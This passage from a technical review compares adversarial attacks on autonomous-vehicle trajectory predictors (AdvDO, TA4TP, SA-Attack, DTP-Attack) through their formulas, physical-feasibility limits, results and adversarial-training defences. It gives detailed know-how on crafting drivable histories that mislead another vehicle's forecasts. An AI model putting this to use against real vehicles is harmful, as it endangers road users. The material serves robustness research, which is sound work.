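### The search over controls

The second stage starts from the reconstructed controls and runs 30 rounds of projected gradient descent. In each round, the bicycle model computes the dense trajectory, the predictor receives the points at the original 2 Hz, and the gradient of the loss determines how to change the acceleration and curvature at every dense step.

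Projection is easy in AdvDO because each control has its own upper and lower limit. If the upper limit on acceleration is 2 m/s² and a gradient step produces 2.6 m/s², AdvDO sets the value to 2 m/s² and leaves the other controls unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' attack would instead shrink the entire perturbation.

Searching over controls also favours smooth changes. Suppose the attack raises the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² throughout the 1.5 seconds that the four points span. The points move forward by 0, 6, 25 and 56 cm, and the acceleration need not come near its limit. A search over positions has to find those four shifts in the right proportion. A 10 cm error in either middle shift changes the acceleration computed at that point by 0.8 m/s².

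### Four loss terms, and which limits are hard

The loss combines four terms. With signs arranged so that the search minimises the total, it is

$$L=-\,l_{\text{obj}}+\alpha\,l_{\text{col}}+\beta\,l_{\text{bh}}+\gamma\,l_{\text{dyn}},\qquad \alpha=0.3,\ \beta=0.1.$$

The published version has a plus sign in front of the first term, although the search has to increase that term and reduce the other three. In *Supplementary Material*, the appendix to the AdvDO paper, Cao, Xiao and colleagues give a formula for each term.

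The attack goal is the average gap between the forecast and the recorded future:

$$l_{\text{obj}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert Y^t-\hat Y^t\rVert_2 .$$

The collision term discourages the attacker's car from coming close to any of the other n − 1 road users:

$$l_{\text{col}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq \text{adv}}\frac{1}{\lVert D_{\text{adv}}-X_i\rVert+1}.$$

A road user at zero distance contributes 1 to the sum, one at 1 m contributes 0.5, and one at 9 m contributes 0.1. The term does not rule out collisions. Wang and colleagues were stricter in AdvSim and discarded every candidate trajectory that hit another road user or left the road.

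The third term keeps the altered history close to the original. With d for the distance between the two trajectories, ε for a tolerance of 1 m and σ for the logistic function, it is

$$l_{\text{bh}}=\frac{d}{\varepsilon}-\sigma\!\Big(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big)+\frac12 .$$

This penalty grows almost linearly with distance, from 0.38 at half a metre to 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m. Cao and colleagues call it soft clipping, a name that suggests it would stay near zero within the tolerance and grow steeply beyond it. After weighting by 0.1, moving from 1 m to 2 m adds less than 0.1 to the loss, while the attack objective can improve by several metres. AdvDO uses the 1 m distance only to set the scale of a mild penalty, whereas Zhang and colleagues used it as an absolute bound.

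The dynamic term applies the same function to heading, speed, acceleration and curvature, after rescaling each so that 0 is its lower limit and 1 its upper limit:

$$l_{\text{dyn}}=\sum_{x\in\{\theta,v,a,\kappa\}}\Big[z_x-\sigma(z_x)+\tfrac12\Big],\qquad z_x=\frac{x-x_{lb}}{x_{ub}-x_{lb}} .$$

This formula must also contain an error, because it rises steadily with x and turns negative below the lower limit. Minimising it would therefore reward a car for braking harder than allowed. The appendix has other errors, including a violation rate with its numerator and denominator swapped, so the software may well have used a correct version. Even if it didn't, the error would hardly matter for acceleration and curvature, because the projection enforces their limits.

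| Requirement | How AdvDO imposes it |
|---|---|
| Positions follow from speed, heading and curvature | Hard: the bicycle model computes every point |
| Acceleration and curvature stay within their limits | Hard: clipped in every round |
| Initial or current state stays as recorded | Hard: fixed before the search |
| Speed and heading stay within their limits | Penalty |
| History stays near the original (1 m tolerance) | Penalty, weight 0.1 |
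| Car keeps away from other road users | Penalty, weight 0.3 |

### Gentle acceleration, but no limit on steering speed

Cao and colleagues took the values of their limits from AdvSim, in which Wang and colleagues limit curvature to ±0.2 per metre, acceleration to ±2 m/s² and lateral acceleration to ±3 m/s². They also cap how fast the curvature may change, at 0.05 per metre per second.

An acceleration limit of 2 m/s² is about a quarter of what ordinary cars can reach when braking. It is also stricter than the 2.55 m/s² that Zhang and colleagues derived from nuScenes, which Cao and colleagues set out to correct. AdvDO's attacks therefore brake and accelerate gently, and an attacker willing to brake hard would have more options than these tests allowed.

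AdvDO constrains turning less well. It bounds heading, speed, acceleration and curvature, but not lateral acceleration or the rate at which curvature changes, so a fast car may still turn more sharply than its tyres allow. The limits would also let the curvature go from full left to full right in a single dense step, which would take eight seconds under AdvSim's cap on the rate of change. The closeness penalty and the smoothing effect of the bicycle model discourage such extremes but don't rule them out.

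### The comparison on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, running each with and without a map on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. AgentFormer is a transformer-based model from 2021 in which one road user's past can directly affect another's forecast.

The baseline, called *search*, is the attack by Zhang and colleagues with its dataset limits. A second version, *search\**, uses the limits from AdvSim and bounds curvature directly. AdvDO also has two versions. *Opt-end* keeps the car's recorded state at the last point of the history, which is its current state. *Opt-init* instead keeps the recorded state at the first point and lets the car end the history somewhere else.

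| Average displacement error (m) | AgentFormer, map | AgentFormer, no map | Trajectron++, map | Trajectron++, no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.88 | 2.10 |
| Dataset limits (*search*) | 2.34 | 2.66 | 2.53 | 2.76 |
| Corrected limits (*search\**) | 1.88 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 2.17 |
| AdvDO, current state fixed (*Opt-end*) | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| AdvDO, initial state fixed (*Opt-init*) | 3.39 | 3.81 | 3.20 | 3.58 |
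| Share of *search* trajectories over the curvature limit | 10% | 9% | 12% | 14% |

For AgentFormer with a map, the dataset-limit attack raised ADE by 28%, but one in ten of its trajectories broke the curvature limit. With corrected limits, the increase was 3%. AdvDO raised ADE by 22% with the current state fixed and by 85% with the initial state fixed. The attacks rank in nearly the same order for the other three models.

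The dataset-limit attack has violation rates of 9% to 14% in this comparison. In a second comparison, which weights errors by their importance to the planner, Cao and colleagues report rates of 11% to 19% for the same four models and do not explain the difference. AdvDO's rate is necessarily zero in both, because the metric covers only curvature, which AdvDO clips in every round.

All the errors in the table are small compared with those Zhang and colleagues reported. They found that their attack raised the error of Trajectron++ with a map from 2.69 m to 6.81 m, but in the table the same attack raises it only from 1.88 m to 2.53 m. This is probably because the errors are averaged differently. In a separate breakdown of the AdvDO attack on AgentFormer, Cao and colleagues give an ADE of 8.12 m for the attacker's own car and 2.03 m for the other road users. The table's figure of 3.39 m lies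 between the two, which is consistent with an average over everyone in the scene, most of whom the attack hardly affects. If so, the comparison between rows still holds, but every row understates the error in the forecast for the attacking car.

### Did the limits remove the effect, or did the search fail?

The drop from 2.34 m to 1.88 m suggests that the original attack worked mainly by breaking the laws of physics. Across the four models, the corrected limits removed between 89% and 100% of the increase in error. For AgentFormer with a map, the final displacement error rose from 3.81 m to 4.78 m under the dataset limits, but only to 3.89 m under the corrected ones.

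A separate defence paper with the same lead author, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), supports this reading. Cao and colleagues attacked AgentFormer on nuScenes with a 1 m deviation bound and no dynamic limits, and the ADE rose from 1.86 m to 8.57 m. When they added the dataset limits of Zhang and colleagues, it rose only to 3.34 m, a 78% smaller increase, which they attributed to the extra constraints. For the two other predictors they tested, adding the limits removed 73% and 79% of the increase. These limits therefore removed about three quarters of a position-space attack's effect, even though they allow some impossible turns. Schumann and colleagues (2025), using a different control-space attack, similarly concluded that keeping trajectories feasible can dramatically reduce the forecast errors an attack achieves.

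AdvDO kept acceleration and curvature within the same limits as *search\** but found histories that did far more damage. *search\** therefore missed harmful histories within those limits, so the first reading cannot be the whole explanation.

The two attacks were not quite equally constrained, however. Zhang and colleagues' method has a hard deviation bound and checks that the car can rejoin its recorded future within the limits. *Opt-init* has neither restriction. *Opt-end* is the fairer comparison because it must finish at the recorded car's exact position and speed. It still raised the error of AgentFormer with a map by 0.40 m and that of Trajectron++ with a map by 0.60 m, while *search\** raised each by 0.05 m. *Opt-end* also achieved between 59% and 92% of the error increase from the dataset-limit attack, which broke the curvature limit. AdvDO's softer distance rule could explain part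 of its larger effect, but its histories were closer to the originals than those of *search* on all five similarity measures that Cao and colleagues report.

The size of the drop also suggests that the search contributed to it. At most 14% of the original attack's trajectories broke the curvature limit. If the correction had affected only those, each would have had to add 4 to 5 m to the average error, and the rest almost nothing. More likely, the correction also weakened attacks that were already within the limit.

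Slow cars are one plausible explanation. Moving a single point sideways by d changes the curvature by roughly 2d/(vΔt)². At 2 Hz, a curvature cap of 0.2 per metre allows a sideways shift of 62 cm for a car moving at 5 m/s but only 2.5 cm at 1 m/s. A gradient step easily exceeds 2.5 cm. The attack then shrinks every shift by the same factor, including harmless ones along the lane.

For faster cars, the corrected limits may have been looser in one respect, because AdvSim's list has no jerk limits. On nuScenes, the jerk limit had been the tightest, capping the shift of one point along the lane at 16 cm, while an acceleration limit of 2 m/s² alone would allow 25 cm. If Cao and colleagues dropped the jerk limits, the attack did less damage even though it had more room for abrupt shifts, and tighter physical limits cannot explain that result.

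Both attacks ran for 30 rounds in these tests, while Zhang and colleagues had allowed up to 100. Cao and colleagues found in their defence paper that their attack converged after about 20 rounds, but its only constraint was a bound on deviation. An attack that repeatedly shrinks its perturbation may need more rounds.

Randomness inside the predictor also makes the search harder. AgentFormer produces several forecasts by drawing random numbers, so the gradient changes with each draw. The defence paper argues that this noise misdirects the search, and replaces the random draw with its most likely value. An attack's result can depend on how well it handles such details, even when the limits stay the same.

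Realistic limits remove most of the error that position-space attacks cause, but a search suited to those limits recovers a good part of it, so a driver could still cause that much error. The 1.88 m figure measures how poorly one attack method works under a curvature cap, not how robust AgentFormer is to drivable attacks.

Comparing AdvDO's 3.39 m with the unrestricted attack's 8.57 m does not reliably show how much vulnerability remains. If AdvDO's figure averages over everyone in the scene and the unrestricted figure mainly reflects attacked vehicles, the comparison overstates how much the limits protect. The 8.12 m for the attacker's own car is nearly as high as the unrestricted result.

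### What fixing the current state changes

Letting the attack change the current state nearly quadruples the increase in error for AgentFormer with a map, from 0.40 m to 1.56 m. Cao and colleagues rightly conclude that the current state is important for prediction, but some of the extra error may not be a mistake by the predictor.

Under *Opt-init*, the car starts where the recorded car did and then departs from its path. Suppose the recorded car drives at constant speed and the attacker's car accelerates at 0.9 m/s² for the 1.5 seconds of the history. The attacker's car finishes 1 m ahead and 1.35 m/s faster. A forecast that holds this new speed constant for the next six seconds is, on average, 5.4 m ahead of the recorded future. This forecast is sensible for a car that really is moving faster, but the 5.4 m counts as error because the forecast is scored against the slower car's future.

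That is a large part of the 8.12 m error that AdvDO achieved on the attacker's own car. Cao and colleagues do not report how much of their error came from such real changes of speed and direction, so the *Opt-init* figures combine the predictor's weakness with the error from scoring it against a recorded future that no longer matches the car's altered motion.

Fixing the current state mostly removes this problem. The car is at the recorded position with the recorded speed and heading, so its driver could still follow the recorded path. The attacker can change only how the car got there. At 2 m/s², the point half a second before the end can move by 25 cm, the one before it by 1 m and the first by 2.25 m, although the closeness penalty discourages the larger shifts.

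These changes can still mislead even a simple forecaster. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² down to its recorded speed covers 25 cm more in the last half second than a car that held that speed. A forecaster that estimates speed from the last two points would be 0.5 m/s too high and would place the car 1.6 m too far ahead on average. A predictor that extrapolates the braking might instead forecast a stop. That would be a reasonable guess about the driver's intentions, so even the *Opt-end* errors are not all mistakes.

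*Opt-end* can do more damage than *Opt-init*. When Cao and colleagues sorted the scenes by curvature, *Opt-end* caused a larger share of forecasts to miss the true path in nearly straight traffic. They suggest that forecasts for such traffic depend less on the current position. *Opt-init*, which has a larger set of options to search, may also have gotten stuck in more of these scenes.

Fixing the current state works only for a single forecast. Over a run of forecasts, the attacker's car would have to pass through every recorded point on time, which leaves almost nothing to alter. For multi-frame attacks, AdvDO therefore optimises one longer trajectory from a fixed starting state, using the summed losses of all the forecasts. The planner simulations used this version, so their results come from attacks that constrain where the car ends up less tightly.

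### Training on feasible and infeasible examples

Adversarial training adds attacked histories, paired with their correct futures, to the training data so that the predictor learns to resist them. Cao and colleagues trained one AgentFormer model on examples from the dataset-limit attack and another on examples from AdvDO, then attacked both.

| Training examples | No attack | Dataset-limit attack | AdvDO, initial state fixed |
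|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 1.83 m | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| From the dataset-limit attack | 2.69 m | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
| From AdvDO | 2.38 m | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training on AdvDO's feasible examples gave lower errors in every column than training on dataset-limit examples, even against the dataset-limit attack. It undid 54% of the increase in error that AdvDO had caused. Both defences made predictions worse in ordinary traffic, where the model trained on dataset-limit examples made larger errors than the undefended model did under the dataset-limit attack.

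Cao and colleagues blame the unrealistic trajectories and call realism essential to this kind of defence. But only about one in ten of the dataset-limit examples exceeded the curvature limit, so most of that training set was feasible by their own measure. The two sets also differed in strength.

The defence paper gives further reason to doubt that infeasible examples are the main problem. In it, Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on position-space attacks with no dynamic limits, which should produce many more undrivable histories. Plain adversarial training again reduced accuracy on unaltered histories, raising the ADE from 1.86 m to 2.56 m. Their method, RobustTraj, kept the ADE at 1.95 m and cut the error under a 1 m attack from 8.57 m to 2.86 m. It used the same kind of undrivable examples, but also trained on unaltered histories, penalised large changes in the model's internal representation,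 and added trajectories generated with a bicycle model.

Drivability clearly helps when the generated trajectories are used as extra training data. In the AdvDO appendix, Cao and colleagues replaced the attack goal with simple instructions, such as moving the car left or forward. Adding the resulting histories to the training data reduced AgentFormer's ADE on unattacked scenes from 1.83 m to 1.69 m.

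## Limits during the search, after it, or only at the final check: TA4TP, SA-Attack and DTP-Attack

AdvDO keeps acceleration and curvature within their limits because it searches over those two quantities. An attack that moves recorded positions needs another way to keep the trajectory drivable, and three such attacks do this at different stages. TA4TP corrects the perturbation in every round of its search. SA-Attack searches for the most damaging shifts within a metre of the original positions, then has a simulated vehicle follow the shifted path. DTP-Attack searches for the smallest change that makes the forecast fail, and tests only the finished trajectory for drivability.

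Correcting a trajectory during the search weakens the attack, but the next gradient step can recover some of the lost strength within the limits. If the correction happens after the search, no gradient steps remain to do this. A final check can only accept or reject the trajectory.

### TA4TP: steering the forecast to a chosen target

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) presents TA4TP, an attack designed to cause one particular wrong forecast. In the paper's example, the predictor in a nearby car forecasts that the attacker will accelerate into the gap between that car and another. An attack that only maximises error might push the forecast to whichever side is easier, which may not endanger anyone.

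The attacker first picks a target position z(t) for each forecast step. TA4TP then looks for the perturbation δ whose forecast ŷ comes closest to the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\lVert \hat y(t)-z(t)\rVert\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad X_n+\delta_n\in C_n\ \text{ for every history point } n.$$

The weights w add up to 1 and grow towards the end of the forecast. C_n is the set of allowed values for the n-th point. Tan and colleagues defined these sets using the one-metre bound and the three-sigma limits on speed, acceleration and jerk from Zhang and colleagues. TA4TP therefore has the same weaknesses as those rules, including the lack of a curvature limit for slow cars.

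TA4TP differs in how it repairs a perturbation that breaks a limit. Zhang and colleagues shrink all the shifts by one common factor, whereas TA4TP gives each point its own factor θ_n and makes the factors as large as possible in total:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_n \theta_n\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad X_n+\theta_n\delta_n\in C_n,\quad 0\le\theta_n\le 1 .$$

Separate factors can preserve considerably larger shifts than a common factor. In the earlier nuScenes example, the car's four points move 15 cm forward, 20 cm forward, 20 cm back and 15 cm back, which breaks the jerk limit in the middle. A common factor reduces the outer shifts to 8 cm and the inner shifts to 11 cm. With separate factors, the outer shifts can stay at 15 cm and the inner shifts can be 13 cm.

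However, the factors depend on each other. A speed is calculated from two positions, an acceleration from three and a jerk from four, so shrinking one shift can push a neighbouring step over its limit. Tan and colleagues write a separate set of limits for each point and find the factors with a simple line search, but they don't explain how the search handles this dependence.

They tested TA4TP on 100 scenarios from each of two datasets, with at most 100 rounds per scenario and without maps:

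| Predictor and dataset | Target's distance from the true future | Forecast's distance from the target | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 2.36 m | 0.14 m | 19 s |
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 1.53 m | 0.11 m | 13 s |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 2.70 m | 0.28 m | 162 s |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.94 m | 0.03 m | 145 s |

The forecasts landed close to their targets, but the targets were close to the true future, on average less than half a lane width away on nuScenes. When Tan and colleagues chose a target that required a much higher speed than the history showed, the attack could not reach it without looser physical limits. An attacker bound by these limits can therefore choose among wrong forecasts near the true future, but cannot reach every target.

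The distances in metres should also be read with caution. Without an attack, GRIP++ has an error of 1.3 cm on Apolloscape in this study, compared with 1.97 m in the study by Zhang and colleagues and 1.66 m in *SA-Attack*. The other three combinations of model and dataset are also several times more accurate than in those studies, and Tan and colleagues do not explain why.

A test with random noise makes the figures even stranger. Tan and colleagues moved each point of the unattacked histories by up to 2% of the average gap between points, which is 10 cm for a car at 10 m/s. The error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes rose from 0.45 m to 3.71 m, close to its usual unattacked error elsewhere. If 10 cm of random noise really multiplied the error by eight, normal tracking noise would cause much of the error an attacker wants. The unattacked histories or the scoring method may instead have been unusual.

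Random noise alone, however, left the forecasts 1.0 to 2.3 m from the chosen targets on average, so the optimisation clearly achieves something that noise does not. Adding the same noise to the attacked histories left the forecasts within 0.10 to 0.51 m of their targets. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack would tolerate a slippery road or a gust of wind.

The search is too slow to run in traffic. Even with only 10 rounds, it took up to 39 seconds per trajectory, many times the duration of the history it alters. Tan and colleagues suggest preparing a library of trajectories in advance. They do not claim that the limits make those trajectories drivable, and they list dynamically feasible attacks as future work.

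### SA-Attack: search first, then drive the result

*SA-Attack* assumes that limits trap a search in poor solutions, so it leaves the dynamics out at first. This assumption is consistent with the AdvDO comparison, in which the position-space attack missed harmful histories that were within its limits. SA-Attack starts from 20 random perturbations and improves each with gradient steps for up to 50 rounds, subject only to the 1 m deviation bound. It keeps the best one and adds a recorded position to each end of the perturbed trajectory. The position added at the end is the first of the recorded future, where the car has to rejoin its original path.

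The resulting reference path may be impossible to drive, so SA-Attack makes a simulated vehicle follow it by *pure pursuit*. In this rule, the vehicle keeps steering towards a point on the path a set distance ahead, called the look-ahead distance. Let L be that distance and ϑ how far the point lies to the side of the vehicle's current heading. The circular arc that starts along the current heading and passes through the point has curvature

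$$\kappa_{\text{desired}}=\frac{2\vartheta}{L^2}.$$

A driver cannot turn the wheel instantly, so a vehicle model limits how much the curvature can change per metre travelled. The vehicle then moves 0.2 m along an arc whose curvature changes steadily from the old value towards the desired one. It looks ahead again from its new position and repeats the procedure until it reaches the recorded future position. SA-Attack samples points at equal intervals along this path to form the altered history.

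The procedure improves on AdvDO's limits by preventing the curvature from jumping from full left to full right in one step and by explicitly defining the path between the sparse 2 Hz samples, in 0.2 m pieces.

Speed enters through the look-ahead distance, which SA-Attack sets to twice the average speed v. Substituting L = 2v gives a sideways acceleration of

$$v^2\kappa_{\text{desired}}=v^2\cdot\frac{2\vartheta}{(2v)^2}=\frac{\vartheta}{2}.$$

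With speed in metres per second, a point 1 m to the side therefore requires a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at any speed. Pure pursuit thus avoids the main weakness of a fixed curvature cap, which is too loose for fast cars. At 1 m/s, however, the same offset requires a curvature of 0.5 per metre, two and a half times the steering limit. The paper caps the rate of change of curvature to represent the steering limit, but this restricts how quickly the wheel turns, not how far.

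#### How much of the perturbation survives the rebuild

A look-ahead distance of twice the speed puts the target point two seconds ahead. The path from the first point of a nuScenes history to the recorded future position covers only 2 to 2.5 seconds, so the simulated vehicle would aim at or near that future position almost from the start, and the altered points in between would hardly affect its steering. If the paper measures speed per half-second step, the target point is one second ahead and the altered points affect the steering more. On Apolloscape, where the history has six points, they affect it more in either case.

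The rebuild also seems to remove changes of speed. SA-Attack gives the simulated vehicle a single average speed and samples its path at equal distances, so the rebuilt car moves at that speed throughout. Suppose the recorded car brakes from 10 m/s to 6 m/s during the two seconds before it reaches the joining point. The rebuilt history then shows a steady 8 m/s. Halfway through, the rebuilt car is 1 m behind the recorded one, and at the moment of the forecast it is going 1 m/s too fast. With no braking in its input, a predictor will put the car too far ahead, even if the first stage has found nothing useful.

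This would explain why the rebuilt trajectories are so gentle. It also means some of the forecast error may come from the rebuild rather than the search. To separate the two, researchers could rebuild unaltered histories in the same way and measure how much the error rises. The paper compares the attacked histories only with the original recordings.

#### SA-Attack's results

*SA-Attack* raised total ADE by 120% and total FDE by 82% across five combinations of predictor and dataset, with 100 scenarios from each dataset. The increase in ADE ranged from 71% for GRIP++ on nuScenes to 328% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Compared with the attack by Zhang and colleagues on nuScenes, it caused more error in Trajectron++ and about the same in GRIP++.

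Its trajectories never needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, about 37% of trajectories needed 2.15 to 4.17 m/s², and about 10% needed more than 6 m/s². If the limits were those Zhang and colleagues list, values above 6 m/s² are impossible on nuScenes but allowed on Apolloscape. The difference between the two attacks may therefore be due as much to Apolloscape's loose statistics as to the methods.

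*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared SA-Attack with the attack by Zhang and colleagues in 250 tests on Argoverse, another public driving dataset. It reports that SA-Attack was both more realistic and more effective in these tests. SA-Attack succeeded in 85.2% of attempts against a predictor called VectorNet and 72.4% against one called TNT, with no physical violations. The attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 49.6% and 11.6%, with violation rates of 62.4% and 14.8%.

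However, this comparison has a serious flaw. For VectorNet, it lists an ADE and FDE of 2.34 m and 4.78 m for the attack by Zhang and colleagues, and 1.88 m and 3.89 m for the version with corrected limits. Cao and colleagues reported the same four numbers in 2022 for a different predictor and dataset, AgentFormer with a map on nuScenes. A coincidence is very unlikely, so at least some of the baseline results probably do not come from a new experiment. Bai and colleagues also do not state which physical limits their violation rate covers.

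Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, also repair the motion afterwards. A neural network trained to imitate real driving generates the altered trajectory, and an optimiser then uses a vehicle model to fit a drivable path to it.

### DTP-Attack: walking along the boundary of failure

*DTP-Attack* (2026) turns the problem around. Instead of looking for the largest error within a distance limit, it fixes the error that counts as a failure and looks for the closest history that causes it:

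$$\min_{X'}\ D(X,X')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d\big(P(X'),Y\big)>\text{threshold}.$$

D is the distance between the original and altered histories, and d measures how wrong the forecast is. To fake a manoeuvre, d is the forecast's average offset from the true future in one chosen direction:

$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y(t)-y(t)\big)\cdot g(t),$$

where g(t) is a vector of length 1 pointing left, right, forwards or backwards. An average offset of 2 m to the side counts as a false turn or lane change, and 3 m along the road as false acceleration or braking. To degrade accuracy in general, d is the ADE or FDE. The ADE threshold is 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape.

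The search uses only whether d exceeds the threshold. It closely resembles the Boundary Attack on image classifiers by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), which also starts from a large successful perturbation and shrinks it while keeping it successful. A nuScenes history has four positions, or eight numbers, so each history can be treated as a point in an eight-dimensional space. A boundary in that space separates histories that make the forecast fail from those that do not.

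DTP-Attack draws random histories near the original until one makes the forecast fail, then moves that history towards the original. It then alternates sideways and forward steps. A sideways step, at right angles to the line back to the original, changes the perturbation's shape but hardly changes its size. A forward step along that line makes the perturbation smaller. If the history produced by either step no longer makes the forecast fail, the attack tries a shorter step. It stops when the forward steps become negligible or after 1,000 iterations.

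In one example, the reported distance fell from 9.48 m to 4.74 m after one query to the predictor and to 1.20 m after 24. It reached 0.29 m after 2,007 queries, about twice the 1,000-query budget the paper sets for its comparisons.

The attacker needs less information than in a white-box attack, but each yes-or-no answer still requires comparing the forecast with the true future. The victim's braking might serve as a crude substitute for that comparison, but an attacker could not repeat the same encounter a thousand times on the road. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of the predictor to query beforehand.

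*DTP-Attack* reports the same unattacked errors as *SA-Attack* for the same five combinations, so their results can stand side by side:

| Predictor and dataset | ADE without attack | ADE under SA-Attack | ADE under DTP-Attack | DTP-Attack's success in faking a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 4.34 m | 7.43 m | 8.27 m | 81% |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 1.66 m | 3.93 m | 4.68 m | 76% |
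| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 m | 7.31 m | 8.15 m | 78% |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 m | 4.28 m | 4.23 m | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 1.99 m | 5.34 m | 4.05 m | 41% |

DTP-Attack raised ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. That factor depends heavily on the chosen thresholds, because the search shrinks the perturbation even when this lowers the error, as long as the error stays at or above the threshold. For Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, the unattacked error of 1.00 m must grow by a factor of 3.5 just to reach the 3.5 m threshold. The table therefore doesn't show which of the two attacks could cause the larger error.

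The method measures how small a perturbation can be and still cause a given failure. According to the paper's summary, this size is less than 0.45 m for faked manoeuvres. But the only sizes the paper lists, from 0.12 to 0.45, are for the ADE results. They are labelled as mean squared errors but given in metres rather than square metres. If the values are squared, 0.45 corresponds to a typical shift of 0.67 m.

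### Does closeness make the motion drivable?

DTP-Attack does not limit acceleration or steering during the search. The paper argues that such limits trap the search, and that plausible motion follows "naturally from proximity preservation". By this reasoning, a history close to a real one would also be drivable.

A deviation bound alone does not guarantee this, since the acceleration a shift requires grows with the square of the sampling rate. At 2 Hz, shifting the four points of a nuScenes history alternately 0.45 m to either side changes the computed acceleration by 7.2 m/s². Shifts of 0.67 m change it by 10.7 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage. The same bound also permits very gentle motion, so the acceleration depends on which of the nearby histories the search picks.

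Minimising distance favours the jagged ones. Consider a simple forecaster that extends the last measured velocity for 12 steps of half a second. If δ₀ is the sideways shift of the last history point and δ₋₁ that of the point before it, the forecast moves sideways by an average of

$$7.5\,\delta_0-6.5\,\delta_{-1}.$$

Shifting the last two points in opposite directions therefore moves the forecast with the least change to the history. The first row below shows the closest history that reaches DTP-Attack's 2 m sideways threshold. The second reaches the same threshold with a steady sideways acceleration.

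| Altered history | Sideways shifts of the four points | Distance from the original | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0, 0, −0.13, 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Steady drift | 0, 0.05, 0.19, 0.43 m | 0.48 m | 0.4 m/s² |

An attack that minimises distance would produce the zigzag rather than the steady drift, which lies more than twice as far from the original but needs only about a quarter of the acceleration. A car could still follow the zigzag at 10 m/s, but at 1 m/s the curvature would be more than six times the steering limit. At 10 Hz, the same zigzag would require an acceleration of over 40 m/s². Learned predictors are more complicated than this forecaster, but many also depend strongly on recent speed and direction, which lets a zigzag change their forecasts with little displacement.

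Schumann and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their attacks on positions produced undrivable 10 Hz histories, even though the points had moved by 20 cm or less on average. One of their control-space attacks moved points further, by 27 cm on average, but the histories were drivable and needed an average acceleration of only 1.8 m/s².

### How many trajectories failed the final check

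*DTP-Attack* counts an attempt as successful only if the forecast crosses the threshold and the altered history satisfies the vehicle model from *SA-Attack*. By this measure, 76 to 81% of attempts succeeded against predictors without a map, and 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. Many of the altered histories that stayed close to the originals were therefore also drivable under that vehicle model, at least at 2 Hz.

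The paper does not report how many of the unsuccessful attempts failed the physical check and how many never crossed the threshold. The check can have rejected at most 19 to 24% of attempts for the predictors without a map, and at most 59% for Trajectron++ with a map. The reported offsets average just over 2 m to the side and 3 m along the road for every predictor, including Trajectron++ with a map, where only 41% of attempts succeeded. If these averages cover all attempts, nearly every attempt probably crossed the threshold, and the physical check accounts for most of the failures. The averages can't be used to estimate how many attempts the check rejected if they cover only the successes.

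The check is probably lenient. The vehicle model, as *SA-Attack* describes it, limits how fast the curvature may change but does not cap acceleration or braking, so it would do little to stop a history that fakes braking with abrupt changes of speed. *SA-Attack* uses the model to generate a path, and *DTP-Attack* does not explain how it applies the model to accept or reject four or six existing points.

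The ADE results seem to include histories that did not meet both requirements. The paper reports them without a success rate or any mention of the check. For Trajectron++ with a map, the average error under attack is 4.05 m, but an attempt on nuScenes counts as successful only if the error exceeds 7.5 m. Unless that predictor had a lower threshold, the average must include failed attempts. If failed attempts left the error at its usual 1.99 m and successful ones raised it to about 8 m, roughly a third succeeded.

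The 1.9- to 4.2-fold rise in ADE is therefore evidence about small changes to the input, which an attacker could make by writing false positions into the software. It does not establish what a driver could achieve. The success rates for faked manoeuvres are better evidence of that, but they are limited because the steering check uses only a handful of points per history.

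## Keeping the intended manoeuvre possible: the 2025 study of Schumann and colleagues

Part of the error measured for AdvDO may have come from cars whose speed or position had changed, so the recorded future was no longer the correct prediction. A small change of direction causes the same problem.

Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s, and the altered history turns its final heading by 0.1 radian, about six degrees. A sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² for one second would do this and move the last recorded point by only half a metre, well within the usual deviation bound. If the car holds this heading, it is 3 m to the side of its old path after three seconds. A predictor that forecasts this has extrapolated the altered motion correctly, yet its final displacement error is 3 m.

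The problem is worse if the car cannot get back to its recorded path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who intends to turn left in front of an oncoming automated vehicle and wants that vehicle to forecast that the car will not turn. If the altered history brings the car to a curve of 10 m radius at 11 m/s, the turn would need 12 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The tyres cannot supply that much, so the car has to go straight on. A forecast that it will go straight on is then correct, and the attacker has not deceived the vehicle, even though the score shows a large error.

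Schumann and colleagues wrote that existing methods alter only the past and disregard what follows, which is slightly unfair. Zhang and colleagues required the car to rejoin its recorded path within their limits, one version of AdvDO fixed the car's current state, and *SA-Attack* uses the recorded future to smooth the junction with the altered history. But these methods tie the car to exact recorded positions, which rules out manoeuvres that a driver could still complete a little earlier, later or further to one side.

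### Altering past and future together

The method extends AdvDO's control-space attack. Schumann and colleagues run the kinematic bicycle model backwards over the recorded history and future to get the acceleration a and curvature κ at every step. The search then adds a change δ to each control, and the model computes a new history and a new future that joins it without a break. The predictor receives only the altered history. Schumann and colleagues use the altered future to check that the car can still complete the manoeuvre.

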